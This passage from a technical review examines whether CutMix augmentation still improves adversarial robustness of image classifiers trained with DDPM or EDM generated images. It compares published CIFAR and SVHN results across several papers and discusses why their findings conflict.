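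Chance exaggerates this pattern a little, because when a DDPM-only network happens to score too high, the DDPM gain looks too large and CutMix's addition too small. But run-to-run variation of a few tenths of a point alone can't produce additions ranging from zero to two points. A more serious limitation is that there are only six comparisons, and they differ in dataset, attack limit and network size all at once.

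#### Weaker attacks make CutMix look better

Whether CutMix seems to help also depends on the attack. Rebuffi and colleagues report accuracy after each stage of AutoAttack, starting with PGD on the cross-entropy loss. The conference paper by Gowal and colleagues gives the same breakdown for the DDPM-only networks under ℓ2. The table shows how many points of accuracy CutMix adds when combined with DDPM images on CIFAR-10, after the first stage and after all four.

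| Attack limit | Network | First stage only | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 1.35 | 0.63 |
| ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 1.87 | 1.36 |
| ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 2.46 | 2.03 |

The first stage overstates the benefit by 0.4 to 0.7 points in all four cases. An experimenter who used only PGD would conclude that CutMix helps the small network under ℓ∞, but the stronger attacks show no gain.

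AA+MT slightly overstates the gains from CutMix on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, the gains are still clearly positive, at 1.25 points for the small network and 1.15 for the large one, compared with 1.62 and 1.35 under AA+MT.

#### Clean accuracy

CutMix improves clean accuracy more consistently than it improves robustness:

| Dataset and attack limit | Network | Neither | CutMix | DDPM | Both | CutMix added to DDPM |
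|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 84.32 | 86.22 | 85.97 | 87.33 | +1.36 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 85.29 | 87.25 | 86.94 | 88.54 | +1.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 88.60 | 91.35 | 90.24 | 91.79 | +1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 90.90 | 92.43 | 90.83 | 92.41 | +1.58 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 59.05 | 62.97 | 59.18 | 62.41 | +3.23 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 59.65 | 65.76 | 60.46 | 63.56 | +3.10 |
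| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 92.87 | 94.52 | 94.15 | 94.39 | +0.24 |

(The preprint gives two figures for the first CutMix entry, 86.22% here and 86.09% in its comparison of network sizes.)

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding CutMix to DDPM images raises clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points. CutMix is worth using even for the small network under ℓ∞, whose robust accuracy doesn't change, because the network classifies 136 more unattacked test images correctly.

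A higher TRADES weight β might convert some of this clean accuracy into robustness, but Rebuffi and colleagues don't report trying this.

CutMix alone gives higher clean accuracy than DDPM images alone in all seven comparisons. On CIFAR-100, adding DDPM images to CutMix lowers the large network's clean accuracy by 2.20 points, from 65.76% to 63.56%, and raises its robustness by 2.04 points.

Generated images improve robust accuracy more than CutMix does, though. Adding DDPM images to training that already uses CutMix raises robust accuracy by 2.04 to 4.13 points, depending on the dataset, attack limit and network. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, DDPM images add 3.23 points to the small network trained with CutMix, even though CutMix adds nothing to the same network trained with DDPM images.

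### CutMix with real extra images

If CutMix adds less when the extra images are better, it should add even less to real photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its owners have since withdrawn because it contained offensive images and derogatory category names. The photographs were more useful than DDPM images. They raised the small network to 63.05% under ℓ∞ without CutMix, compared with 60.73% for DDPM images.

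The table shows robust accuracy with the extra photographs, and the change from CutMix with either kind of extra image.

| Attack limit | Network | Photographs, pad-and-crop | Photographs, CutMix | Change with photographs | Change with DDPM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 63.05 | 62.06 | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 65.88 | 66.56 | +0.68 | +0.62 |
| ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 80.08 | 80.96 | +0.88 | +1.32 |
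| ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 81.04 | 82.23 | +1.19 | +2.07 |

In three of the four comparisons, CutMix helps a network trained with photographs less than one trained with DDPM images. The exception is the large network under ℓ∞, where the effects of CutMix differ by only 0.06 points.

When trained with extra photographs, the small network loses 0.99 points from CutMix under ℓ∞. Rebuffi's group expected this, because they consider extra photographs more useful than augmented ones and think the network lacks the capacity to benefit from both. The loss is probably too large to be chance. But the same network with the same photographs gains 0.88 points from CutMix under ℓ2, so 36 million parameters aren't always too few to benefit from both. The ℓ∞ task seems harder, since robust accuracies are about 15 points lower, and it may leave the network less capacity to learn from CutMix images.

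CutMix raises clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images) by 0.48 to 1.72 points in all four cases, even when it reduces robustness.

CutMix and DDPM images together don't fully replace the photographs. Under ℓ∞, the large network reaches 64.20% with both, 1.68 points below the 65.88% it reaches with photographs and plain pad-and-crop.

### What the nearest-neighbour analysis measures

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the larger gain from DDPM images with their nearest-neighbour comparison, which has four steps:

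1. Take 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and all 10,000 test images, and pass them through a VGG network, an ordinary image classifier whose internal activations are a common measure of how similar two images look (LPIPS).
2. Reduce the 124,928 activations for each image to 100 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.
3. Produce 10,000 images with each augmentation or generator, and process them in the same way.
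4. For each new image, find the closest image among the training images, the test images and the other new images of the same kind.

New photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10 should be equally likely to fall near a training image, a test image or one another, so the ideal is a third each. The results, in percent:

| Kind of image | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Closest to another of its kind |
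|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 95.93 | 0.32 | 3.75 |
| Cutout | 94.15 | 0.22 | 5.63 |
| CutMix | 84.04 | 4.45 | 11.51 |
| VDVAE | 6.71 | 5.76 | 87.53 |
| BigGAN | 11.53 | 10.51 | 77.96 |
| DDPM | 21.79 | 20.16 | 58.05 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 30.12 | 29.20 | 40.68 |

The extra photographs come close to the ideal. DDPM images are closer to it than images from the other generators, which tend to resemble one another. CutMix images mostly stay near the training set, though less so than MixUp and Cutout images.

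Much of the contrast between CutMix and DDPM comes from how the images are made. A CutMix image often contains most of one training photograph, so that photograph is likely to be its closest neighbour. The 84% figure mainly shows that a composite still looks like one of its sources. A DDPM image has no single source photograph unless the model has memorised one.

#### How much DDPM might be copying

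The analysis could miss some memorisation because the comparison includes only 10,000 of the 50,000 images the diffusion model was trained on. If the model copied a training image, there is a one-in-five chance that the original is in the comparison.

DDPM images are closest to a training image 1.63 percentage points more often than to a test image. If near-copies caused all of that excess, they would make up roughly 8% of the DDPM images, about five times the excess.

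The estimate changes greatly with the details of the analysis. The conference paper by Gowal and colleagues repeats it with a DDPM set that the paper describes as unfiltered. With the same VGG features, 31.20% of the images are closest to a training image and 26.39% to a test image, which would imply that about 24% of the images are near-copies. With features from Inception, another image classifier, the figures are 29.29% and 29.17%, which would imply that less than 1% are.

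The choice of feature network also matters for CutMix. With Inception features, the share of CutMix images closest to a training image falls from 84% to 60%. The contrast with DDPM keeps the same direction but changes in size. Gowal's group call the distance inaccurate and advise caution in interpreting the numbers.

#### What distance leaves out

The difference looks much smaller on another measurement in the conference paper. Gowal and colleagues found the closest test image to each new image, then calculated the share of the test set that was matched at least once. This share was 49.10% for DDPM images, 45.63% for CutMix images, and 52.27% for the CIFAR-10 training images themselves. So CutMix images cover nearly as much of the test set as DDPM images, even though they lie closer to their sources.

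Distance does not reliably predict robustness. With Inception features, DDPM has the highest share of images closest to a test image, followed by StyleGAN2, BigGAN and VDVAE, and robust accuracy follows the same order. This pattern does not hold once augmentations are included. Only 7.40% of CutMix images are closest to a test image, about half the share for BigGAN, yet CutMix gives a WRN-28-10 1.51 points more robust accuracy. RandAugment has a slightly higher share than CutMix, at 8.85%, but improves robustness only about a third as much.

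Images that Gowal's group drew from a simple Gaussian distribution fitted to each class are an even clearer exception. They are extremely blurry, and more than 99% of them have another image from the same set as their nearest neighbor. A million of them still raised the small network's robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

One reason for these mismatches is that the distance ignores labels. A horse image and the same image with a quarter of an airplane pasted over it are close by this measure, though CutMix trains the network to give them different answers. The VGG and Inception networks also had non-robust training, so images with similar features in those networks may still affect a robust classifier's training differently.

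The analysis gives only weak support for the claim that the two methods complement each other. Images from different regions of feature space could produce gains that add up, but the small network under ℓ∞ gains nothing from combining the two methods. Neither group measured CutMix composites made from DDPM images, which would be necessary to see what CutMix adds to the variety of a DDPM set.

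## Six augmentations tested with one million EDM images, and why the results conflict

Wang and colleagues tested whether augmentation still helps once good generated images are available. They trained a small network with pad-and-crop and flips, then with each of five alternatives, and kept the rest of the training setup fixed. None of the five improved robust accuracy, and CutMix did worst.

Each run trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and one million EDM images, against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Each batch held 512 images, 30% of them real. Training used TRADES with β = 5, a ten-step PGD attack, label smoothing of 0.1 and weight averaging with τ = 0.995. It ran for 400 epochs, with the learning rate falling from 0.2 on a cosine schedule. Every run used early stopping. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

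| Augmentation | Clean | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop with flips | 91.12 | 64.61 | 63.35 | |
| Cutout | 91.25 | 64.54 | 63.30 | −0.05 |
| IDBH | 91.08 | 64.41 | 63.24 | −0.11 |
| RandAugment | 91.14 | 64.39 | 63.12 | −0.23 |
| AutoAugment | 91.23 | 64.07 | 62.86 | −0.49 |
| CutMix | 91.08 | 64.34 | 62.81 | −0.54 |

Five runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.12 points in robust accuracy and 0.15 in clean accuracy. CutMix and AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy by more than four standard deviations, so their losses are probably real. Cutout and IDBH showed no clear difference from pad-and-crop, and RandAugment's loss is borderline. No augmentation changed clean accuracy by more than 0.13 points, which is less than one standard deviation.

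Five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports deviations between 0.09 and 0.27 points, depending on β, for the same architecture trained with DDPM images. Even with a deviation of 0.27 points, the loss from CutMix would be twice as large.

CutMix loses only 0.27 points under PGD, half of what it loses under AutoAttack. AutoAugment comes last under PGD instead. In Rebuffi and colleagues' networks, weaker attacks also made CutMix look better than it is.

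Wang and colleagues didn't test TrivialAugment or MixUp. TrivialAugment scored below AutoAugment in every direct comparison without generated images, so there is little reason to expect it to beat pad-and-crop here, but this is only a guess.

### How far the two papers disagree

The two papers' conclusions conflict more than their measurements do. Rebuffi and colleagues called CutMix and generated images complementary mainly because of gains with the large network, under the ℓ2 limit, and on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues didn't test CutMix in any of those settings. Both groups tested it with a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, where Rebuffi and colleagues found no change in robust accuracy and Wang and colleagues found a loss of 0.54 points. Run-to-run variation could account for that difference.

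The disagreement about clean accuracy is harder to dismiss. In the same setting, CutMix raised clean accuracy by 1.36 points with DDPM images and lowered it by 0.04 with EDM images. Wang and colleagues' EDM baseline made fewer errors, but this explains only part of the difference. The 1.36-point gain is about a tenth of the DDPM network's errors on unattacked images. The same proportional reduction would have raised the EDM network's clean accuracy by almost 0.9 points, six times the standard deviation.

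Wang and colleagues cite Gowal and colleagues' 2021 conference paper for the claim that CutMix suits generated images, but that paper's main text reports no results for the combination. The results are in Rebuffi and colleagues' preprint, so its experiment is the one to compare with.

The two recipes share the network, TRADES, the ten attack steps, the 3:7 mix of real and generated images and the value of τ. They differ in at least these settings:

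| Setting | Rebuffi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | DDPM, without class labels | EDM, given a class |
| Labels of generated images | from a classifier | the requested class |
| Label smoothing | none listed | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 512 |
| Epochs | 800 (preprint) | 400 |
| Images processed in training | 40 million | 20 million |
| Length of the weight average | about four epochs | about two epochs |
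| Initial learning rate | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Code | DeepMind's own | Rade's PyTorch version |
| Runs per setting | two, keeping the better on held-out images | one, except for the baseline |

(The learning rate of 0.4 is Pang and colleagues' account of the earlier recipe.)

No experiment changes these settings one at a time with CutMix switched on and off, so the evidence for each possible explanation is indirect.

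### Code and tuning

Wang and colleagues suspect the benefit of augmentation depends on the implementation. They cite Pang and colleagues, who trained with a million DDPM images and left out CutMix because its effectiveness "may rely on the specific implementation of parallel computing". Pang and colleagues give no CutMix results and don't say which part of the implementation they mean.

Parallel computing could matter because training on several processors splits each batch between them. DeepMind trained its small network on 32 cores, so each core processed 32 images from a batch of 1,024. Wang and colleagues used four GPUs with 128 images on each.

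- Many CutMix programs draw one patch size and position and use it for every image they receive. If each core runs its own copy of such a program, one training step contains 32 different patches. If the program runs once on the whole batch, every image gets the same patch, and some steps barely change the images while others replace nearly everything.
- Batch normalisation layers often compute their means and standard deviations separately on each processor. Statistics from 32 images are noisier than statistics from 128, and the noise may interact with CutMix.

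Both are guesses, and none of these papers tests either.

Addepalli and colleagues provide better evidence that details of the code can determine how well CutMix performs. They worked without generated images and measured robust accuracy under the GAMA attack. In their own code, CutMix did worse than no augmentation. Following a suggestion in DeepMind's repository, they then moved to Rade's code and undid two of its features in turn. One is the Swish activation function, a smooth alternative to the usual ReLU. The other is that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, doesn't apply to the batch normalisation layers.

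| Code and network | Training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, ResNet-18 | no augmentation | 76.32 | 43.20 |
| Their own, ResNet-18 | pad-and-crop with flips | 82.41 | 50.00 |
| Their own, ResNet-18 | CutMix | 79.03 | 41.57 |
| Rade's, PreAct ResNet-18 | CutMix | 81.67 | 49.18 |
| Rade's, PreAct ResNet-18 | CutMix, ReLU instead of Swish | 81.03 | 46.60 |
| Rade's, PreAct ResNet-18 | CutMix, weight decay on batch normalisation | 70.66 | 36.36 |

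Switching to ReLU lowers robust accuracy by 2.58 points, and applying weight decay to the batch normalisation layers lowers it by 12.82 points. Pad-and-crop reached 50.00% in code that appears to have both features, so they seem to hurt CutMix much more than pad-and-crop. But Addepalli and colleagues didn't run pad-and-crop in Rade's code, so the experiment doesn't show that CutMix is better than pad-and-crop there.

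These two details probably can't explain Wang and colleagues' result, because they used Swish and built on Rade's code. But if one unremarkable setting can lower CutMix's score by more than twelve points, some other unreported difference could easily lower it by half a point.

Wang and colleagues' tuning also favoured pad-and-crop. Rebuffi and colleagues tuned each augmentation on held-out images. Wang and colleagues report no such search, and they chose β, the label smoothing and the share of real images in experiments with pad-and-crop. Each of those choices changes robust accuracy by a few tenths of a point. With pad-and-crop, changing β from 5 to 4 lowers it by 0.24 points, and removing label smoothing lowers it by 0.52. If CutMix works best with different values, retuning might raise its robust accuracy by a similar amount, which would close much of the gap.

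The simplest way to check the code would be to run it without generated images, where CutMix should add about three points to a WRN-28-10 with weight averaging. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report doing this. If their CutMix also failed there, the cause would be the code or its settings, not the generated images.

### No robust overfitting left to remove

Without generated images, CutMix helps largely by preventing robust accuracy from falling late in training. A million EDM images already prevent this fall. In Wang and colleagues' baseline, the best epoch, chosen using held-out images, was the 394th of 400, and robust accuracy was 0.15 points higher at the last epoch than at that one.

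The schedule also limits the benefit of weight averaging. By epoch 394 the learning rate is close to zero, so the network hardly changes over the two epochs that the average covers. Even if CutMix makes snapshots from different stages of training disagree more, the snapshots in this average should be almost identical.

This explains well why the large gains disappear for other augmentations as well as CutMix. IDBH improved a WRN-34-10 by 2.4 points without generated images but adds nothing here. The drop with AutoAugment also fits, since without generated images it helped networks that overfitted badly and hurt those that didn't.

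The absence of overfitting doesn't explain the conflict, however. DDPM images also remove the late fall in robust accuracy, and Rebuffi and colleagues also lowered the learning rate to zero along a cosine curve, yet CutMix still raised it by one to two points in several of their other settings. Nor can the absence of overfitting by itself make CutMix lower accuracy. CutMix must do some harm, which the benefit of less overfitting normally outweighs.

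Wang and colleagues' other experiments suggest a way to test this. With 100,000 generated images, robust accuracy fell by 5.43 points from the best epoch to the last. With 200,000 it fell by 0.80 points, and with 500,000 it did not fall. If CutMix helps only by preventing this fall, it should help with 100,000 images and stop helping by 500,000, but Wang and colleagues compared augmentations only with one million.

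### Label smoothing and the source of the labels

CutMix softens labels by dividing them between two classes, but Wang and colleagues had already softened theirs with label smoothing. In their recipe, raising the smoothing share s above 0.1 lowers robust accuracy.

CutMix can be roughly converted to an equivalent amount of label smoothing. With Rebuffi and colleagues' patch settings, the pasted patch covers about 32% of the image on average, and nine times out of ten it comes from another class. The original class therefore keeps an average label weight of about 0.71, which smoothing with s = 0.1 lowers to 0.65. Smoothing alone would need s ≈ 0.39 to reach the same weight. Wang and colleagues' results with s = 0.4 (62.87%) and with CutMix (62.81%) are very close.

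The match may be a coincidence. The patch settings are unknown, and a CutMix label carries information that a smoothed label doesn't, because the second class is in the picture. Softer labels also can't explain the loss from AutoAugment, which is almost as large even though AutoAugment leaves labels unchanged.

Label smoothing is a more convincing explanation for the missing gain in clean accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing alone raised clean accuracy by 0.72 points, about half the gain from CutMix with DDPM images. If both work partly by keeping the network from becoming too confident, adding one to a recipe that already uses the other should help less.

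Pang and colleagues' results also suggest that CutMix isn't the only way to get this gain. They replaced the KL divergence in TRADES with the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between two sets of class probabilities. With DDPM images, β = 5 and no CutMix, their WRN-28-10 averaged 87.19% clean and 61.05% robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 87.33% and 60.73% with CutMix. On the WRN-70-16, the squared error with β = 4 gave about the same clean accuracy as CutMix (88.57% against 88.54%), but its robust accuracy was 0.46 points lower, at 63.74%. Pang and colleagues trained for half as long, so that difference may not come from CutMix.

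CutMix worked better with DDPM images than with EDM images, and the source of the labels might help explain why. A fallible classifier labels the DDPM images but not the EDM images. CutMix might help with wrong labels by giving the network less reason to become certain of any one label, which would make it more useful with DDPM images. Wrong labels might instead do more damage under CutMix, but that would have favored EDM images.

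Wang and colleagues did compare the two kinds of label with pad-and-crop. When they generated EDM images without a class and let a classifier label them, robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 62.45% and clean accuracy from 91.12% to 89.76%. These images also had a slightly worse FID, so the labels may not account for the whole drop. Repeating the comparison with CutMix or running CutMix with s = 0, neither of which they report, would show whether the label source affects CutMix's results.

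### Length of training

Harder images take longer to learn, so 400 epochs may have been too few for CutMix. Wang and colleagues describe underfitting at 400 epochs in a different experiment, which used 20 million generated images and batches of 2,048. Robust accuracy in that experiment rose from 63.69% after 400 epochs to 67.31% after 2,400. But with batches that large, 400 epochs amount to fewer than 10,000 weight updates. The augmentation comparison had about 39,000, so it was much less likely to have stopped too early.

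With one million EDM images, Wang and colleagues doubled both the batch size and the number of epochs, so the network processed twice as many images in the same number of updates. Robust accuracy rose from 63.35% to 63.96%. So even pad-and-crop hadn't reached its highest possible accuracy in the augmentation comparison, and a harder augmentation may have been further from its own.

Some evidence from training without generated images suggests that CutMix needs longer training. Addepalli and colleagues obtained results from Rebuffi's group for a WRN-34-10 trained with CutMix for only 110 epochs. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 57.60%, against 56.92% for TRADES without CutMix. That 0.68-point gain is much smaller than the 2.96 points CutMix added for the same architecture after 400 epochs. However, the two gains were measured with different attacks, and it isn't clear whether the two 110-epoch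 networks were otherwise trained the same way. Since PGD tends to overstate CutMix's benefit, the real gain at 110 epochs may have been even smaller.

Published accounts differ on whether the DDPM runs lasted 800 epochs or 400. If they lasted 800, those networks processed twice as many images as Wang and colleagues' did, and training length could explain the conflict. If they lasted 400, the networks processed the same number of images in half as many weight updates, and training length would not explain why CutMix did worse with EDM images.

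### Network size and image quality

A small network may lack the capacity to learn from both millions of useful images and the extra variety of CutMix. Gowal and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this in their analysis of when a classifier trained on generated images can match one trained on the true distribution of images. A network of limited size needs training images that follow the true distribution closely, because fitting unrealistic images leaves less capacity for realistic ones. A network of unlimited size only needs every kind of realistic image to appear sometimes, as long as the labels are right and no generated image contradicts them. CutMix produces unrealistic images, such as a horse with a rectangle of airplane pasted over it, so it should suit large networks better.

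They tested the theory with BigGAN images in place of real ones. The training set was 99% blurry images from a simple Gaussian model and 1% BigGAN images, and the test set was all BigGAN images. Once the 1% included all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than a ResNet-18. The gap shrank when most of the training images came from BigGAN. Network size therefore mattered most when much of the training set looked unlike the test set. The experiment didn't include CutMix, whose composites are far more realistic than the blurry images.

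Results with CutMix mostly follow the same pattern, with larger networks benefiting and smaller ones not. Addepalli and colleagues list published AutoAttack scores for Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training, a method that averages the weights of earlier versions of the network and uses no generated images. Adding CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 51.3% to 49.1% but raised that of a WRN-34-10 from 55.67% to 56.03%. With DDPM images under ℓ∞, CutMix helped Rebuffi and colleagues' large network on CIFAR-10 but not their small one.

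Network size alone can't explain the conflict, because both groups used a WRN-28-10. But a network of that size may have less to gain from CutMix when its other images are more useful. With Rebuffi and colleagues' extra photographs, the WRN-28-10 reached 63.05% robust accuracy without CutMix, close to the 63.35% reached with EDM images. Adding CutMix lowered robust accuracy by 0.99 points with the photographs and 0.54 points with the EDM images, but did not lower it with the less useful DDPM images.

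On this reading, the loss Wang and colleagues measured is roughly what one would have predicted from the earlier paper for better generated images. This seems the most likely explanation for the difference in robust accuracy, because it doesn't require a coding error and is based on measurements of CutMix itself. But it relies on comparing three kinds of extra image across two papers, with only one or two runs for most settings. It also doesn't explain clean accuracy, which CutMix raised by 0.48 points with photographs and left unchanged with EDM images.

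Two results count against the idea that the network was too small. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 improved with longer training on the same million images, so it had not reached its limit after 400 epochs, and what looks like a lack of capacity may partly be a lack of training time. The same architecture also gained from CutMix with DDPM images under ℓ2 and on CIFAR-100.

Testing a larger network would separate these possibilities better than any other single change. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 on a million EDM images with the same batch size and number of epochs, and it reached 65.54%, 2.19 points above the small network, but they tested only pad-and-crop. If EDM images behave like photographs, CutMix should add about the 0.68 points it gave Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-70-16. If CutMix lowers robust accuracy on the larger network too, network size probably doesn't explain the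 conflict, and the code and the label smoothing become the most likely explanations.

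## Augmentation in recipes with 5 to 100 million generated images

It would be most useful to know whether CutMix still helps in the largest training runs, which combine big networks with tens or hundreds of millions of good generated images. The runs below don't show this because none has a counterpart that differs only in its augmentation, and some of the published accounts don't name the augmentation.

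### Which augmentation each recipe uses

The first run at this scale is in the 2021 conference paper by Gowal and colleagues, who trained for 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images. Their setup appendix names no augmentation, but pad-and-crop is a fairly safe guess. With one million images, their WRN-70-16 scores 63.58%, the same figure that Rebuffi and colleagues' preprint gives for training without CutMix. The preprint gives 64.20% with CutMix. For the larger run, Gowal and colleagues report changing only the number of images and epochs. DeepMind also published the run in its paper on generated images, not in the companion paper on augmentation.

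Wang and colleagues state under each of their main results tables that they left CutMix out, and they name padding, cropping and flipping as their default. They base this choice on their six-way comparison of augmentations, which used one million EDM images and a WRN-28-10. Their best CIFAR-10 run used fifty times as many generated images as that comparison, a network with seven times as many parameters, and five times as many epochs. They also made the same choice for the ℓ2 limit, CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet, where they had not compared augmentations.

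A setting that is best with one million generated images isn't always best with more. Wang and colleagues found that 30% real images worked best with one million generated images, but with five million, 20% did better by 0.05 to 0.20 points in all three schedules they tried. These differences are consistent but close to the noise. Repeating the augmentation comparison at full scale would have taken far more compute, since one run with 50 million images and a WRN-70-16 takes about two weeks on eight A100 GPUs.

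Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did the largest run, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the number and quality of the generated images, so they trained more than 200 networks, varying all three. They took their attack, loss, label smoothing and weight averaging from Wang and colleagues. Their list of settings doesn't mention augmentation, and they report no run that varies it. If they also took their augmentation from Wang and colleagues, they used pad-and-crop with flips.

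Their best network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images drawn from 300 million distinct generated ones and the real training set, with one real image for every seven generated. It reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, a record at the time.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit.

| Recipe | Generated images | Network | Augmentation | Varied at this scale? | Robust (%) |
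|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million, DDPM | ResNet-18 | not named | no | 58.50 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million, DDPM | WRN-28-10 | not named | no | 63.38 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million, DDPM | WRN-70-16 | not named | no | 66.10 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million, EDM | WRN-28-10 | pad-and-crop with flips | no, only with 1 million | 67.31 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million, EDM | WRN-28-10 | pad-and-crop with flips | no, only with 1 million | 67.17 |
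| Wang and colleagues | 5 million, EDM | WRN-70-16 | pad-and-crop with flips | no, only with 1 million | 67.92 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million, EDM | WRN-70-16 | pad-and-crop with flips | no, only with 1 million | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million, three generators | WRN-94-16 | not named | no | 73.71 |

Between the last two results, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) improved the network itself. In *Robust Principles*, they changed the ratio of depth to width, the first layers and the design of the residual blocks. Bartoldson and colleagues credit them with raising the best robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07%. That gain comes from the architecture, so it is not evidence about augmentation.

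In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, but did not compare augmentations for use with generated images. The attacks included geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style, with no limit on the size of the change. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 points on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13. However, the models differed in architecture, training method and data all at once.

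Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks with masks drawn over half of the training images, a kind of augmentation. The networks learned to cope with masks of other shapes but not with masks in new colours. This suggests that an augmentation may not protect against changes unlike its own, although small ℓ∞ perturbations are a very different kind of attack.

### What a record without CutMix can show

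The table is weak evidence against CutMix, even though the best networks seem to have been trained without it, because the research teams didn't choose independently. Wang and colleagues followed Pang and colleagues in leaving CutMix out, and added only the comparison with one million images. Bartoldson and colleagues then followed Wang and colleagues. The choice to omit CutMix from two successive record-setting recipes therefore rests on one comparison with one small network.

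The other changes were also large enough to hide a benefit from CutMix. With one million generated images each, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 reached 65.54% without CutMix, and Rebuffi and colleagues' reached 64.20% with it. CutMix added 0.62 points to the second network, while the better generator and the other differences between the recipes added 1.96 points to the first, about three times as much. A recipe can lose 0.62 points by omitting CutMix and still set a record, since Wang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network beat the previous best by 4.58 points, more than seven times what CutMix had added to Rebuffi and colleagues' large network in the same setting.

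### Why augmentation may matter less with more images

With more generated images, each one appears fewer times during training. The table shows the average number of times each image appears, calculated from the number of epochs and the share of real images.

| Generated images | Network | Images processed | Times each real image appears | Times each generated image appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
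| 1 million (six-way comparison) | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 120 | 14 |
| 5 million | WRN-70-16 | 40 million | 160 | 6.4 |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 120 million | 480 | 4.8 |
| 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 400 | 1.6 |
| 300 million | WRN-94-16 | 500 million | about 1,250 | about 1.5 |

Augmentation makes a repeated image look different each time. When a generated image appears only once or twice, there is little repetition to disguise. Wang and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much repetition lowers robust accuracy. In 400-epoch runs with a WRN-28-10, robust accuracy was 64.05% with five million generated images, each appearing about three times, and 64.53% with 50 million, most of which never appeared. If augmentation helped only by disguising repetition, it could raise robust accuracy by about half a percentage point with five million images and not at all with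 50 million.

CutMix also has less opportunity to help in the other ways it is known to. Robust accuracy no longer falls late in training, and in Wang and colleagues' run with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, it differed by 0.01 points between the best epoch and the last. Weight averaging covers a smaller part of the run than in the six-way comparison, about four epochs out of 2,000 with 50 million images instead of two out of 400.

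The DDPM results allow a rough comparison between adding CutMix and adding more images. The last column comes from Gowal and colleagues' 100-million-image run, which also trained for longer.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | 1 million | 1 million with CutMix | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Robust | 60.73 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| WRN-28-10 | Clean | 85.97 | 87.33 | 87.50 |
| WRN-70-16 | Robust | 63.58 | 64.20 | 66.10 |
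| WRN-70-16 | Clean | 86.94 | 88.54 | 88.74 |

CutMix with one million images raises clean accuracy nearly 90% as much as using 100 million images and a longer schedule. If both correct the same mistakes, CutMix would add little clean accuracy at 100 million images. CutMix raises robust accuracy a quarter as much as the extra images do on the large network, and not at all on the small one. Nobody in either study combined CutMix with 100 million images, so the figures don't establish whether the gains would overlap.

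A small network probably has no capacity left for a harder task at this scale. With 20 million images, Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10, which has 36 million parameters, reached 67.14% after 1,600 epochs, 67.22% after 2,000 and 67.31% after 2,400. With 50 million images and 1,600 epochs, it reached 67.17%. Neither longer training nor more images made much difference by then. Similarly, Bartoldson and colleagues found that their small networks underfitted when the generated set was large and of good quality. They left networks under 100 million parameters out of their main fits once the set exceeded ten million good images.

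CutMix may also do more harm as networks become more robust. When AutoAttack succeeds against a very robust network, it often changes what the picture shows. Of the 2,629 test images on which it fooled the WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, after three people and GPT-4 had tried to classify them. They also give an example in which the weaker attack used in training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog. CutMix leaves less of each object visible, so an attack should have less to alter before the label becomes wrong, and more training images would then have labels that no longer fit them. This is a guess, because their experiments didn't include CutMix.

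### Why augmentation may still help

Some of these objections apply mainly to small networks. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 improved from 67.92% with five million images and 800 epochs to 70.69% with 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, so it had plenty of capacity left with five million images. The same architecture gained from CutMix with one million DDPM images, but the WRN-28-10 didn't. CutMix images also take longer to learn, and the long schedules in these recipes provide that time. The six-way comparison used neither a large network nor a long schedule, so it is a poor guide to runs that use both.

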